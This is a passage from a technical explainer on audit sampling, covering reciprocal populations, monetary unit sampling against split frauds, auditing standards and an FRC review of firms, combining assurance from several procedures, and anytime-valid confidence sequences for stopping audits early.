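A reciprocal population is a separate source in which an auditor can find items missing from the ledger. Paragraph .17 of the PCAOB's *AS 2315* states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and should select from a source that includes them. Its two examples are sampling payments made after the year-end to look for unrecorded debts to suppliers, and sampling shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales.

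To test for unrecorded debts, an auditor starts from a payment and looks for the debt in the ledger, whereas a test for overstatement starts from a ledger entry and looks for the document that supports it. Suppose the company's financial year ends on 31 December and it pays suppliers £6 million in January and February. With an interval of £125,000, the auditor selects 48 of those pounds and finds the payments they belong to. GAO's auditors then check when the company received the goods or services. The debt should be in the year-end ledger if the company received them before the year-end, but not if it received them afterwards. GAO also includes invoices that the company has received but not yet paid.

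Because each payment has a known amount, auditors can apply monetary unit sampling to payments as usual. In GAO's method, the book value is the payment and the audited value is the part of it that the company correctly recorded as a debt. If the company paid $10,000 for an old debt that it had left out of the ledger, the audited value is zero and the taint is 1.00. A £100,000 debt recorded at £1,000 would have a taint of 0.99 and an 80% chance of selection in the list of payments, compared with −99 and 0.8% in the ledger.

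The formulas for the upper limit then apply unchanged. If the auditor finds no omissions among the 48 selected pounds, the limit is £375,000, and one wholly omitted debt raises it to £593,750. These limits cover only debts that the company paid in January and February. A debt that it pays in June, or settles from a bank account the auditor doesn't know about, is not on the list. Waiting longer would add more payments to the list but delay the audit.

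Shipping documents are harder to use because many don't show a monetary amount. GAO's manual suggests selecting shipments at random or at even intervals, starting with a sample at least 25% larger than monetary unit sampling would need. The 25% is a rough figure, since the correct size can't be calculated without the individual amounts. For £10 million of sales and a tolerable misstatement of £500,000, monetary unit sampling would need 60 items, so the sample of shipments would start at 75 or more.

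If the auditor finds an invoice for each of the 75 shipments, the 95% upper limit on the share of unbilled shipments is about 4%. On £10 million of sales, that is £400,000, which is below the tolerable amount. But this calculation assumes that unbilled shipments are no larger on average than the others. If the company forgot to bill one £600,000 shipment among several thousand, the auditor would probably miss it.

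Auditors can also gather evidence of omissions without sampling documents. In the AICPA's case study, Jones relied on broad comparisons of the accounts and a test for missing inventory to satisfy himself that the company had billed all its shipments. Goods shipped without an invoice leave the company with less stock than its records show. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* includes the completeness of accounts payable in what an auditor can test by writing to outside parties. The auditor should use purchase records to choose which suppliers to write to, because the company may owe a large amount to a supplier with a recorded balance of zero.

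Double-entry bookkeeping links accounts to one another, so auditors do not need a reciprocal population for every account. A company that fails to record a sale on credit understates both its revenue and the amount its customers owe. A test for missing revenue also provides evidence about missing customer balances. GAO allows auditors to test assets and expenses for overstatement, test debts, equity and revenue for understatement, and rely on these links for evidence about the opposite errors. It warns that this approach gives less assurance if auditors don't test the related accounts. In a first audit, when auditors know less about how the accounts interact, GAO generally expects them to test significant accounts in both directions.

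### Hiding errors in many small items

An employee who knows that auditors concentrate on large amounts might try to spread a fraud over many small entries. Accounting staff at the healthcare company HealthSouth did this for years, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused five of the company's employees of fraud. The staff knew that the auditors questioned additions to property and equipment above a certain size, so they kept the false additions at each facility below it. False amounts totalling up to nearly $80 million a quarter were divided among one employee's numerous accounts.

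Splitting a fraud into smaller invoices works against a fixed threshold, because the auditor examines nothing below it, but is much less effective against monetary unit sampling. The table shows the chance that an auditor examines none of the false invoices when £500,000 of the £10 million ledger is false. It assumes 5,000 entries, 80 selections and, for monetary unit sampling, a fixed interval through a shuffled list.

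| How the employee splits the £500,000 | Auditor checks everything above £10,000 | Equal-chance sample | Monetary unit sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice of £500,000 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Five invoices of £100,000 | 0% | 92% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 invoices of £500 | 100% | almost 0% | 1.7% |

On average, four of the 80 selected pounds fall in the thousand false £500 invoices. Splitting these into even smaller invoices would not reduce that average, because they would still contain 5% of the recorded money. The upper limit on total overstatement is therefore as reliable for many small false invoices as for a few larger ones.

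That protection applies to the total rather than to each fraud. If the employee invents only £50,000, the sample misses it 60% of the time if it is a single invoice and about 67% of the time if it is split into a hundred invoices of £500. The auditor accepted this risk by setting the tolerable misstatement at £500,000.

The auditor must also recognise a false invoice after selecting it. The SEC alleged that by mid-2002 about a third of HealthSouth's reported property and equipment was false. A random sample of only ten dollars from that total would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one false dollar. But the SEC also alleged that when auditors questioned one entry, an employee altered an invoice from another facility to support it. If an auditor accepts forged paperwork four times in five, a ledger that is 5% false looks like one that is 1% false, and a sample of 80 pounds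 would reveal no error 45% of the time.

An employee who understands the selection rule has more to gain from recording too little than from splitting a fraud into small pieces. Suppose they bill a customer £100,000, enter £1,000 in the ledger and keep the rest of the payment. An auditor sampling the ledger with a £125,000 interval has a 0.8% chance of examining that entry. If the auditor instead uses the same interval to sample shipping documents that show the value of the goods, the chance of examining the shipment is 80%, unless the employee can alter those documents as well.

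## What auditing standards require and what firms do

No general auditing standard requires monetary unit sampling. The standards set conditions that any sample must meet and let the auditor choose the method. Most of the formulas and tables described so far come from guides and manuals, which have less authority than the standards but more influence on daily practice.

### Standards and guidance

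The PCAOB's AS 2315, which is binding, allows both statistical and nonstatistical sampling. An auditor using nonstatistical sampling considers the same factors, such as tolerable misstatement, but uses judgement to set the sample size and evaluate the result. Probability-proportional-to-size selection appears in the standard only in a footnote, as one of several acceptable kinds of random selection.

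The international standard, ISA 530, takes the same position. Its British version defines monetary unit sampling in an appendix, but the FRC notes that it does not prescribe any particular approach or statistical model.

Under either standard, every item in the population must have a chance of selection, and the auditor must project the errors found onto the whole population. The PCAOB expects a properly designed nonstatistical sample, which relies on judgement instead of statistics, to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. An auditor who chooses a nonstatistical sample therefore saves the cost of training staff, designing the sample and selecting the items, but should not expect to test fewer items.

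Comparing only the projected misstatement with the tolerable amount does not measure sampling risk. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000 and a projected misstatement of $10,000. The auditor "may be reasonably assured" that the true misstatement is tolerable, provided that the sample was appropriate. The conclusion depends heavily on that proviso. Suppose the sample is a monetary unit sample with a single error. With 93 units, the Stringer bound at 95% confidence is just under $50,000, and the account passes. With 60 units, the same projection gives a bound of $67,500, which is above the tolerable amount. Comparing only the projection with the tolerable amount would give the same result for both samples.

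AS 2315 dates from 1983, and its sampling requirements have changed little in substance since. An amendment due to take effect on 15 December 2026 affects only the paragraph on nonsampling risk, so the rules on designing and evaluating samples will not change.

The AICPA's guide gives the detail that the standards leave out. Its 2025 edition still covers statistical and nonstatistical methods, with case studies of monetary unit sampling and classical variables sampling. No standard requires the guide's methods, but the FRC found that most of the large firms it reviewed had based their own methods on them.

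The GAO goes further in its June 2026 manual, under which auditors who need a sample should generally use a statistical one. They should generally use monetary unit sampling if they know the amount of each item, are looking mainly for overstatement, and expect little total misstatement and no item to be wrong by more than its recorded amount. Auditors outside the GAO may use cut-offs other than its 10% and 30% error rates to choose between methods.

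In 2013, the European Commission issued detailed guidance for national auditors of European Union spending. That guidance is advisory, but the Commission's 2023 regulation on zero and negative items is legally binding. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, separately estimates how much of the budget was spent in breach of the rules. Apelblat (2026), in *The devil in the details*, reports an estimate of 3.8% for 2025, up from 3.6% for 2024. The Court compares this estimate with a threshold of 2%, and it gave an adverse opinion on spending for the seventh year in a row. It gave a clean opinion on the accounts, because a payment that breaks the rules can still be recorded correctly.

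The Commission wrote detailed sampling guidance for cohesion funding, which is regional spending. The Court's report on 2024 still found material errors, especially in that funding, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*.

### How seven large firms choose their samples

In 2023 the FRC reviewed sampling at seven firms: PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton. It compared their written methods and software, questioned their staff, and looked at working papers from eight inspections. The reviewers relied largely on what the firms told them and did not have direct access to the full audit files. The review is therefore more reliable on the firms' methods than on how well audit teams apply them.

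Three of the seven firms followed the AICPA's methods with small additions, and the other four had added substantial guidance and some preferences of their own. Five firms let the audit team choose the selection method. One preferred monetary unit sampling because it can be easier to apply consistently, and another preferred nonstatistical sampling, which it said gave broadly similar results.

Most firms require their teams to use a sample-size calculator. The team enters the population size, performance materiality, the assessed risk, any items it will test separately and any evidence from other work. Performance materiality is an amount set below materiality for the accounts as a whole, and the sample-size formula uses it as the tolerable misstatement.

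The FRC gave each firm's calculator the same case: a population of £31.5 million, performance materiality of £1.2 million, the highest level of risk and no evidence from other procedures. The resulting sample sizes ranged from 71 to 79 items. The simple formula gives 79 at 95% confidence with no expected misstatement, and 71 would correspond to about 93% confidence. (The FRC describes the population as 27 times performance materiality, but the ratio is 26.25.) So firms with different preferences arrive at nearly the same sample size when the inputs are fixed.

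They differ more in the confidence they require at each level of risk. The table shows the FRC's generalised ranges and the sample size the simple formula gives for the same £31.5 million population.

| Assessed risk | Confidence required | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 61–79 |
| High | 80–90% | 43–61 |
| Medium | 70% | 32 |
| Low | 33–50% | 11–19 |

The FRC makes the common mistake of explaining a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. If that were right, firms would be approving low-risk accounts that had as little as a one-in-three probability of being free of material misstatement.

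A weak test can be enough for a low-risk account. Suppose that 5% of low-risk accounts are materially misstated and a test exposes 40% of those. If every sound account passes, about 3% of the accounts that pass are misstated. Now suppose that half of the accounts with a significant risk are misstated and a stronger test exposes 95% of those. If every sound account passes again, about 5% of the accounts that pass are misstated. An account that passes the weaker test is therefore no more likely to be misstated than one that passes the stronger test, provided that the low-risk accounts really are low-risk.

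After testing the items, the firms project any errors. Most of their tools for monetary unit sampling do this automatically. For other samples, the firms use one of two formulas:

- the ratio method multiplies the error rate in the sample by the book value of the population;
- the difference method multiplies the average error per item by the number of items.

In the £10 million ledger with 5,000 entries, an equal-chance sample of 80 entries might have a total book value of £200,000 and contain £2,000 of errors. The ratio method applies the sample's 1% error rate to the £10 million, which gives £100,000. The difference method multiplies the average error of £25 per sampled entry by 5,000 entries, which gives £125,000. The estimates differ because the sampled entries happen to be larger than average. Neither formula suits a monetary unit sample, which includes large entries more often by design.

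The FRC found no significant deficiencies in the firms' methods, but some firms had trouble explaining them. The firms' global networks had developed the models, sometimes decades earlier, and three British firms relied heavily on colleagues abroad to answer the FRC's questions about the statistics. A British firm remains responsible for its methods even when its global network developed them.

### Weaknesses in the working papers

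The calculators agree when given the same inputs, but in a real audit the team chooses those inputs. The FRC's main criticisms were of these choices. Teams often reduced the sample by claiming that other procedures had already given them assurance, usually without giving a reason. Where the FRC disagreed with the claim, in most cases the team had tested too few items to reach a conclusion, though in two cases it had tested more than it needed to.

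Teams were equally brief about which items they examined individually before sampling the rest. When they gave a reason, it was usually a rule such as testing everything above 50% of performance materiality, with little or no explanation of why they chose 50%. In the FRC's test case, that rule would cover items above £600,000, but monetary unit sampling is already certain to select any item above about £399,000, so the rule adds nothing to such a sample. With equal-chance selection, items of up to half of performance materiality are tested only if they happen to be selected.

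In several inspections, the sample-size calculator recorded the selection as "Random" when the team had selected haphazardly. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid conscious bias. Both standards permit it in a nonstatistical sample, and it was useful when ledgers were on paper. But people are poor at picking without a pattern, and even an auditor trying to be fair may skip an entry with awkward paperwork.

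Mislabelling a haphazard sample matters because nobody can calculate a confidence level from one. The FRC found that this mislabelling sometimes led to potentially inaccurate projections. Some calculators draw the random sample, but others only give the number of items and leave the team to pick them, which makes the mistake easy to make. All seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance to make random selection the clear preference.

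Most of these problems would show up on the GAO's form for documenting a monetary unit sample. The auditor records the confidence level, the tolerable and expected misstatement, the interval, the assurance taken from other tests, and the random start or the seed the software used to generate it. With the population file and the seed, a reviewer can draw the sample again and check whether it contains the same items. For each error below the interval, the auditor also records whether it should be projected and, if not, why not.

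Audit teams also commonly confused testing amounts with other kinds of testing. Before relying on a report that the company has produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices by age, auditors check a small fixed number of its entries against the underlying system. They can use the same items to test both the report and the balance. In the FRC's example, a team needs 40 items to test the balance and 15 to test the report, so it selects 40, tests the amounts on all of them and uses 15 of them to check the report. Some teams tested the amounts on only the smaller number of items. One firm had stopped using samples to test yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a transaction had the right tax rate, after its own reviews found too many mistakes.

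### Combining evidence from several procedures

A sample is seldom an auditor's only evidence about an account. The auditor may also have tested the company's controls, such as a second approval for large payments. Auditors often use analytical procedures too, in which they predict a balance, for instance payroll from the number of staff and their average pay, and investigate any large difference. Each kind of evidence justifies a smaller sample.

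The FRC illustrates the reasoning with a high-risk balance that needs 90% confidence. It adds 60% from tests of controls to 30% from the sample.

The sum does not work. The following check is not part of the FRC's review, but it needs only a little arithmetic. If controls give 60% confidence, they would miss a material misstatement 40% of the time. A sample with 30% confidence would miss it 70% of the time. If the two are independent, both miss it with probability

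0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28

so the combined confidence is 72%. To reach 90%, the chance that both fail has to be 10%, which means the sample may miss no more than 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%, of the misstatements that reach it. The sample therefore has to supply 75% confidence.

The difference in work is large. For the £31.5 million population, the simple formula gives these sample sizes:

| How the auditor allows for the controls | Confidence from the sample | Items | Chance that controls and sample both miss |
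|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 90% | 61 | not applicable |
| Multiplying the risks | 75% | 37 | 10% |
| Adding the confidences | 30% | 10 | 27% |

(The last figure is slightly below 28% because the sample size is rounded up.)

Adding assurance percentages can also give absurd results. If controls give 60% assurance and an analytical procedure gives 40%, the total is 100%, and the auditor would be certain without examining any invoices. Multiplying the risks (40% × 60%) gives a combined risk of 24%, or 76% assurance.

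Adding the detection rates would be correct if the two procedures never caught the same misstatement. The sample would then have to find 30 of every 100 material misstatements, all of them among the 40 that the controls missed. That is a success rate of 75% on those 40, the same figure that multiplication requires. A random sample of ten items is no better at finding misstatements that the controls missed than at finding any others, because its chance of success depends on how much misstated money remains in the ledger, not on how it got there.

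The assumption of independence can fail in the other direction too. A forged delivery note that deceived the manager who approved an invoice may well deceive the auditor who samples the invoice. The true combined confidence is then below 72%, and enlarging the sample does not help much. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a reply from the customer.

The PCAOB uses multiplication in an appendix to AS 2315. Its audit risk model is

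AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the chance that a material misstatement remains after all the work. IR, inherent risk, is the susceptibility of the account to such a misstatement before any controls. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or detect it, AP the risk that analytical procedures and other tests miss it, and TD the risk that the sample misses it. For the FRC's example, with inherent risk at its maximum of 1, no analytical procedures and an allowed audit risk of 10%, the model gives

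TD = 0.10 / (1 × 0.40 × 1) = 0.25

which again means 75% confidence from the sample.

These risks can be multiplied whether or not the procedures are independent, because they are defined as a chain of conditional probabilities. TD is the risk that the sample misses a misstatement given that the controls and the other procedures have already missed it, and AP is defined in the same way. Independence matters when an auditor estimates how well an analytical procedure works in general and then uses that figure for the harder cases that the controls missed.

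The PCAOB tabulates TD for an audit risk of 5% and the maximum inherent risk. For the £10 million ledger with a tolerable misstatement of £500,000, its values give the following sample sizes. A dash means the other evidence is already enough under the model.

| Risk that controls fail | Other tests miss 10% | Other tests miss 30% | Other tests miss 50% | No other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | – | 14 |
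| 30% | – | 12 | 22 | 36 |
| 50% | – | 22 | 33 | 47 |
| 100% | 14 | 36 | 47 | 60 |

Two procedures that each catch half of all material misstatements reduce the sample from 60 to 33. An auditor who mistakenly added the two 50% confidence levels would get 100% and skip the sample.

The figures in the GAO manual's table are much closer to what multiplication would give than to what addition would give, though the manual does not print this formula beside the table. GAO auditors aim for 95% assurance from the whole audit. They need less from the sample if an analytical procedure gives partial assurance, meaning it would more likely than not detect a material misstatement.

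| Risk of misstatement | Sample alone | Sample with partial analytical evidence | Items for the £10 million ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 50% | 20, falling to 14 |
| Moderate | 86% | 77% | 40, falling to 30 |
| High | 95% | 92% | 60, falling to 51 |

In the high-risk row, the permitted chance of missing a misstatement rises from 5% to 8%. If the risks multiply, the GAO is assuming that the analytical procedure misses about 63% of material misstatements. The moderate row implies 61% and the low row 74%. All three are more cautious than the GAO's own description of the procedure as more likely than not to succeed, which implies that it misses fewer than 50%. If an auditor instead subtracted the high-risk row's implied 37% confidence from 95%, the sample would need only 58% confidence and 18 items, compared with 51 items using the GAO's figure.

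The FRC called its illustration generalised and did not publish the formulas in the firms' calculators. Some of those formulas may multiply the risks, but a team that learned the method from the illustration would test far too few items, which is the fault the FRC found most often.

Even when the arithmetic is correct, auditors must use judgement to choose the inputs. To test a control that operates many times a day, firms examine between 10 and 60 occasions when it should have operated, using the numbers near either end of that range only in special cases. If the auditor examines 25 occasions and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 9% at 90% confidence. Two firms let a team plan for one failure by examining 40 occasions, which gives about the same limit if one failure is found. Neither result shows what share of material misstatements the control would stop, because a control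 that works every time may address the wrong risk.

At most firms, a central technical team sets in advance how much credit auditors can take for other evidence. The FRC reports ranges of 40% to 60% for analytical procedures and 20% to 60% for data analytics. Fixed options stop a team from inventing a convenient number, but the number can still be wrong. If a team claims 60% from controls that justify only 30%, and correctly takes 75% from the sample, the combined chance of a miss is 17.5% instead of the planned 10%. The PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid that leaves out some relevant factors. The model is most useful for showing how quickly the required sample grows as an auditor becomes less sure of the other evidence.

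### Sampling beside data analytics

Data analytics is the use of software to examine every record in a population, for example by matching each sale to an order, a delivery and a payment. This seems to make sampling unnecessary.

The seven firms disagreed in 2023 about how far other methods would replace sampling. Some told the FRC that tests of individual items, usually chosen by sampling, were still their main source of evidence in most audits. They hoped to sample less by testing controls more. Many clients could not supply good enough data for analytics, and the firms struggled to recruit people with the right skills. Others had begun to replace some sampling, most often in tests of revenue, and one expected sampling to become a "last resort" for cases where neither controls nor analytics would provide enough evidence. Even these firms expected to keep using samples to test controls and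 to check the reports that clients gave them.

Firms' tools may have improved since then, but the main guides still include sampling. The 2025 edition of the AICPA's guide advises on when to sample and when to test everything, and the GAO's 2026 manual treats statistical sampling as the normal choice when an auditor cannot rely on other tests alone.

The risk model is one reason to expect sampling to shrink slowly. At 95% confidence, the FRC's £31.5 million test case needs 79 items. Data analytics that provide 20% assurance would reduce that to 73, and analytics that provide 60%, the top of the firms' range, would reduce it to 55. If controls, an analytical procedure and data analytics each provided 60%, the combined chance of missing a material misstatement would be 6.4%. This is above the 5% allowed, so the auditor would still need to test about seven items. The calculation assumes the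 three are independent, which is doubtful when two of them use the same company data.

The other evidence can replace the sample entirely only if it provides the required confidence by itself. The GAO allows this for an analytical procedure that is extremely effective and persuasive, but expects it to be rare when the risk of misstatement is high. It also forbids relying entirely on analytical procedures for a significant risk if the controls are ineffective.

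Reading every record removes sampling risk from that check, but not the risk that the records agree with one another and are all false. An employee who invents a sale can also invent the order and the delivery note, and software that matches the three will pass it. An auditor who samples 79 pounds and writes to the customers concerned checks far fewer sales but gets evidence from outside the company. The GAO ranks evidence from independent third parties above evidence from within the organisation.

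Analytics can also help an auditor decide where to look. Suppose software flags 40 unusual entries worth £1.5 million in the £31.5 million population, and the auditor examines them all. That may be the quickest way to find errors, but it provides little evidence about the unflagged £30 million. If performance materiality stays at £1.2 million, a sample of the remainder needs 75 items, only four fewer than a sample of the full population. This sample is the auditor's only direct test of whether the software flagged the right entries.

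## Limits that let an audit stop early

Every upper limit described so far assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Many auditors would rather examine invoices one at a time and stop once the evidence is good enough, which requires a different kind of limit. *Monetary Unit Acceptance Sampling* (Rohrbach, 1983) covered both fixed-size plans and plans that allow early stopping.

### What repeated checking does to a fixed limit

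Suppose the £10 million ledger contains £500,000 of invented invoices. An auditor draws pounds one at a time, recalculates the 95% Stringer bound after each draw, and accepts the ledger as soon as the bound is £500,000 or less. That happens at the 60th draw if none of the pounds drawn is false, and at the 95th if one is.

| False pounds found | Draws needed to pass | Chance of having accepted by then |
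|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 95 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 126 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 156 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 184 | 10.9% |
| 5 | 211 | 11.8% |

An auditor who calculated the bound only once, at any of these sample sizes, would run a risk of about 5%, but one who keeps checking runs a higher risk, for the same reason as an auditor who extends a sample only after it fails. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe the same problem in online experiments, where staff watch results as they come in but use formulas meant for a fixed sample.

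Their remedy is a confidence sequence, an idea that Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967. It is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that *all* contain the truth with the stated probability. If *m*\* is the true misstated share of the ledger, *C*ₜ the interval after *t* draws and δ the permitted risk, then

P(*m*\* is in *C*ₜ for every *t*) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at each draw, while a 95% confidence sequence has a 5% chance of being wrong at any point across all draws. An auditor using a confidence sequence can therefore stop at any point and for any reason. Its intervals are wider, though Howard and colleagues found a version that stays less than twice as wide as the usual survey interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

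Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, built such sequences for draws in which every item has the same chance of being picked. In one example, they drew balls from an urn and could stop after 61 draws, when the intervals for the numbers of green and red balls no longer overlapped.

### Betting against each possible misstatement

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues extended the method to items of unequal value in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), which PwC funded. They imagine a bettor who starts with £1 to bet against each candidate value *m* of the misstated share, such as 1%, 2% or 5%, and tries to increase that stake by showing that the candidate is wrong.

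At each step the auditor draws one invoice from those not yet examined, with probability proportional to book value, and finds its taint *f*. If the invoice makes up a share π of the total book value and had a chance *q* of selection at that draw, the reweighted taint is

*Z*ₜ = *f* × π / *q*

When items are selected by value, π / *q* is the share of the ledger's money still unexamined before the draw. On the first draw that share is 1, so *Z* equals the taint.

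The auditor then compares *Z*ₜ with μₜ(*m*), the misstatement that would still be in the unexamined invoices if *m* were the true total. This is *m* minus the misstatement already found, as a share of total book value. The bettor's wealth changes to

*W*ₜ(*m*) = *W*ₜ₋₁(*m*) × [1 + λₜ(*m*) × (*Z*ₜ − μₜ(*m*))]

The bet λ must be fixed before the draw and small enough that wealth cannot fall below zero. A positive bet increases wealth when the auditor finds more misstatement than the candidate implies, and a negative bet increases it when the auditor finds less.

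Take the candidate *m* = 5%, which means £500,000 of overstatement, and a first bet of −0.9. If the first invoice is correct, wealth rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or £1.045. If it has a taint of 0.25, wealth falls to £0.82, and if it is wholly false, to £0.145. When invented invoices really do make up 5% of the ledger, the average result is

0.95 × 1.045 + 0.05 × 0.145 = 1

so the bet is fair. The same holds at every draw and for any selection rule that gives every unexamined invoice a chance. Dividing by *q* offsets the chance of selection, just as dividing by book value did when projecting errors, so the average of *Z* is always the misstatement that remains.

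The auditor discards a candidate once the wealth against it reaches 1/δ, which is £20 at 95% confidence. The remaining candidates form the interval. At fair odds, a bettor's average wealth stays at £1 whatever rule they use to stop. If more than one bettor in twenty reached £20 and stopped there, the average would be above £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. This means the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the true share.

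Any bet chosen in advance gives a valid limit, but the size of the bet affects how soon the auditor can stop. The table shows how many pounds they must draw to rule out an overstatement of £500,000 or more in the £10 million ledger, if each invoice is a tiny part of the total and the bet stays the same throughout.

| Bet | Wealth after a correct pound | Wealth after a wholly false pound | Draws needed, none false | Draws needed, one false |
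|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.025 | × 0.525 | 122 | 149 |
| −0.9 | × 1.045 | × 0.145 | 69 | 113 |
| −1.0 | × 1.05 | × 0.05 | 62 | 124 |
| −1.053 (the largest allowed) | × 1.053 | × 0 | 59 | never |

With the largest bet, the audit needs only 59 error-free draws, the same as an exact fixed-sample test, but a single false pound takes all the bettor's money and rules out any recovery. A bet of −0.9 requires ten more error-free draws but lets the bettor recover from an error. Under the Stringer bound, a fixed sample would need 60 draws with no errors or 95 with one.

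Being able to keep sampling is more valuable than those figures suggest. As calculated earlier, an auditor using a fixed sample of 80 would fail a ledger with £78,000 of invented invoices about 46% of the time. With a bet of −0.9, the auditor would accept the same ledger after 69 draws in 58% of audits, and after about 106 draws on average. They could keep drawing until the ledger passed without raising the 5% risk of accepting a bad one.

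Shekhar and colleagues adjust the bet as the audit proceeds. Their rule divides the sum of the past differences *Z* − μ by the sum of their squares, then scales the result to keep wealth from going negative. It approximates the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule that maximises the average growth in the logarithm of wealth. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) averages the wealth from 1,001 bets instead of relying on one, which is valid because an average of fair bets is also fair.

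In practice, auditors request documents in batches. Shekhar and colleagues allow for this by averaging the payoffs in each batch, but this slows the growth of wealth. At a bet of −1.0, a batch of ten correct invoices would raise wealth by 5%, instead of 63% if wealth were updated after each invoice. Selection by value makes the averaging unnecessary, because the chances depend only on book values, not on what the auditor finds. The auditor can therefore draw the whole order in advance, request the first twenty sets of documents, and update the wealth one invoice at a time.

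### Limits that are certain

The invoices the auditor has already checked also put firm limits on the total overstatement. It is at least the amount found so far, and at most that amount plus the book value of everything still unexamined. These limits do not depend on probability, provided that no invoice is overstated by more than its book value.

The certain limits are most useful when a few items hold most of the money. Suppose twenty contracts make up £9.6 million of a £10 million ledger, and the auditor examines all twenty and finds £100,000 of overstatement. The total overstatement must then lie between £100,000 and £500,000. If the £10 million were instead spread over 5,000 modest invoices, the limits would stay wide until late in the audit. After the auditor had checked £650,000 of invoices without finding an error, the overstatement could still be as much as £9.35 million.

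At each step, Shekhar and colleagues keep only the values that lie within both the certain limits and the betting interval and that were kept at every earlier step. The resulting interval therefore never widens as the audit goes on.

### The best item to draw next

Because the bets are fair under any selection rule, the auditor is free to choose the one that eliminates wrong candidates fastest. Shekhar and colleagues look for the rule that makes the logarithm of wealth grow most at the next draw. For small bets, that growth is at least

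λ(*Z* − μ) − λ²(*Z* − μ)²

The average of the first term is the same for every selection rule, because the average of *Z* is always the remaining misstatement. Only the second term depends on the rule, and its average is smallest when *Z* varies least. Since *Z* = *f*π/*q*, it doesn't vary at all if

*q* is proportional to π × *f*

The ideal chance of selection is therefore proportional to the item's misstatement in money (its value times its taint). In the earlier five-item population, with $280 of error in $2,000, the wholly false $100 item would have a 100/280 chance of selection. Its reweighted taint would be 1.00 × 0.05 / 0.357, or 0.14. The other four items also give 0.14, which is the true misstated share, so every draw gives the correct estimate.

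An auditor who knew the taints would not need a sample. When an auditor has no reason to expect a higher taint in one invoice than in another, selecting invoices in proportion to value times taint is the same as selecting them in proportion to value, as monetary unit sampling does.

Selecting entries by value also limits the effect of any single misstatement, which allows larger bets. Suppose an auditor instead gives all 5,000 entries in the £10 million ledger an equal chance of selection, and one of them is a £300,000 invoice. If that invoice were wholly false, its *Z* would be 0.03 / 0.0002, or 150. The bettor must be able to cover that loss, so a bet against high misstatement can be no larger than about 1/150. A correct first invoice then raises the wealth against the 5% candidate by at most 0.03%. With selection by value, *Z* can never exceed 1, and a correct first invoice can raise that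 wealth by up to 5.3%.

Selection by value is a safe choice but not always the best one. In the five-item population, the standard deviation of *Z* is 0.21 with selection by value and 0.06 with equal chances, because the errors are of similar size whatever the book value, which the auditor could not have known beforehand.

A model's predictions of the taints can narrow the interval without the auditor having to trust them. After each draw, the auditor subtracts the average prediction from the prediction for the item drawn, and uses a multiple of the difference to cancel some of the chance variation in *Z*. The difference averages zero however bad the model is, so the guarantee still holds. The auditor sets the multiple from earlier draws so that it shrinks if the predictions turn out to be useless.

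Using predictions to choose the items is riskier. Shekhar and colleagues also consider drawing items in proportion to their value times their predicted taint, but recommend it only when every prediction is known to be within a fixed percentage of the truth. Under this method, an invoice with a predicted taint of zero would never be drawn.

### Simulated audits

Shekhar and colleagues tested these rules on artificial populations, typically of 200 transactions. Each population contained large and small items, with the large ones on average 10 to 1,000 times as valuable. In one pattern the large items had taints of 0.4 to 0.5 and the small ones 0.001 to 0.01, and in the other these ranges were swapped. The researchers ran 500 trials with ε = δ = 0.05, so each audit stopped once a 95% confidence sequence was at most five percentage points wide.

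Selection by value gave narrower intervals than equal-chance selection in all four combinations of taint pattern and share of large items, and needed noticeably fewer audits. The advantage was greatest when only a fifth of the items were large. Without the certain limits, equal-chance selection required auditing every transaction.

When the predicted taints were within 10% of the true ones, drawing by value times predicted taint worked even better. The researchers then used unreliable predictions only to correct *Z*, as described above. This saved many audits when the predictions followed the taints closely, but few otherwise.

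These populations are unlike most real ledgers because every item has some error, whereas most real invoices have none. When large items carry the high taints and make up at least a fifth of all items, roughly a third or more of the recorded money is false, far above the 5% an auditor might tolerate. The trials are good evidence that value-weighted selection helps when values are very unequal, but they don't show how many audits it would save in a ledger with only a few errors.

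Shekhar and colleagues also ran a test with real values and invented errors. They treated house prices from King County, in the US state of Washington, as recorded amounts. They made up taints for a tenth of the sales and trained a model on these to generate the rest. In audits of 250 sales, selecting sales by value again required far fewer checks than selecting them with equal chances. Adding a second model's predictions helped more when their correlation with the invented taints was 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

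### A set width or a tolerable amount

All these trials measured how soon the auditor could estimate the misstated share to a set precision. An auditor deciding whether a ledger is acceptable needs to know whether the overstatement exceeds a tolerable amount, say £500,000 for the £10 million ledger. A width of five percentage points is also £500,000 on that ledger, so the audit might stop with an interval from £300,000 to £800,000, which leaves the auditor unable to tell. An interval from £600,000 to £2 million is much wider, but it lies entirely above the tolerable amount, so the auditor can decide.

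The same confidence sequence can serve either purpose if the auditor changes the stopping rule. Shekhar and colleagues sketch a test that stops early only when the whole interval is above the tolerable amount, so a sound ledger would usually get a full check. Auditors more often need to accept the ledger as soon as the whole interval is below that amount. The 69 and 113 draws calculated earlier are for this rule, and *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes a similar one for election audits. If managers correct each error the auditor finds, the auditor subtracts those errors from both ends of the interval and tests what remains.

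### Methods from 2026

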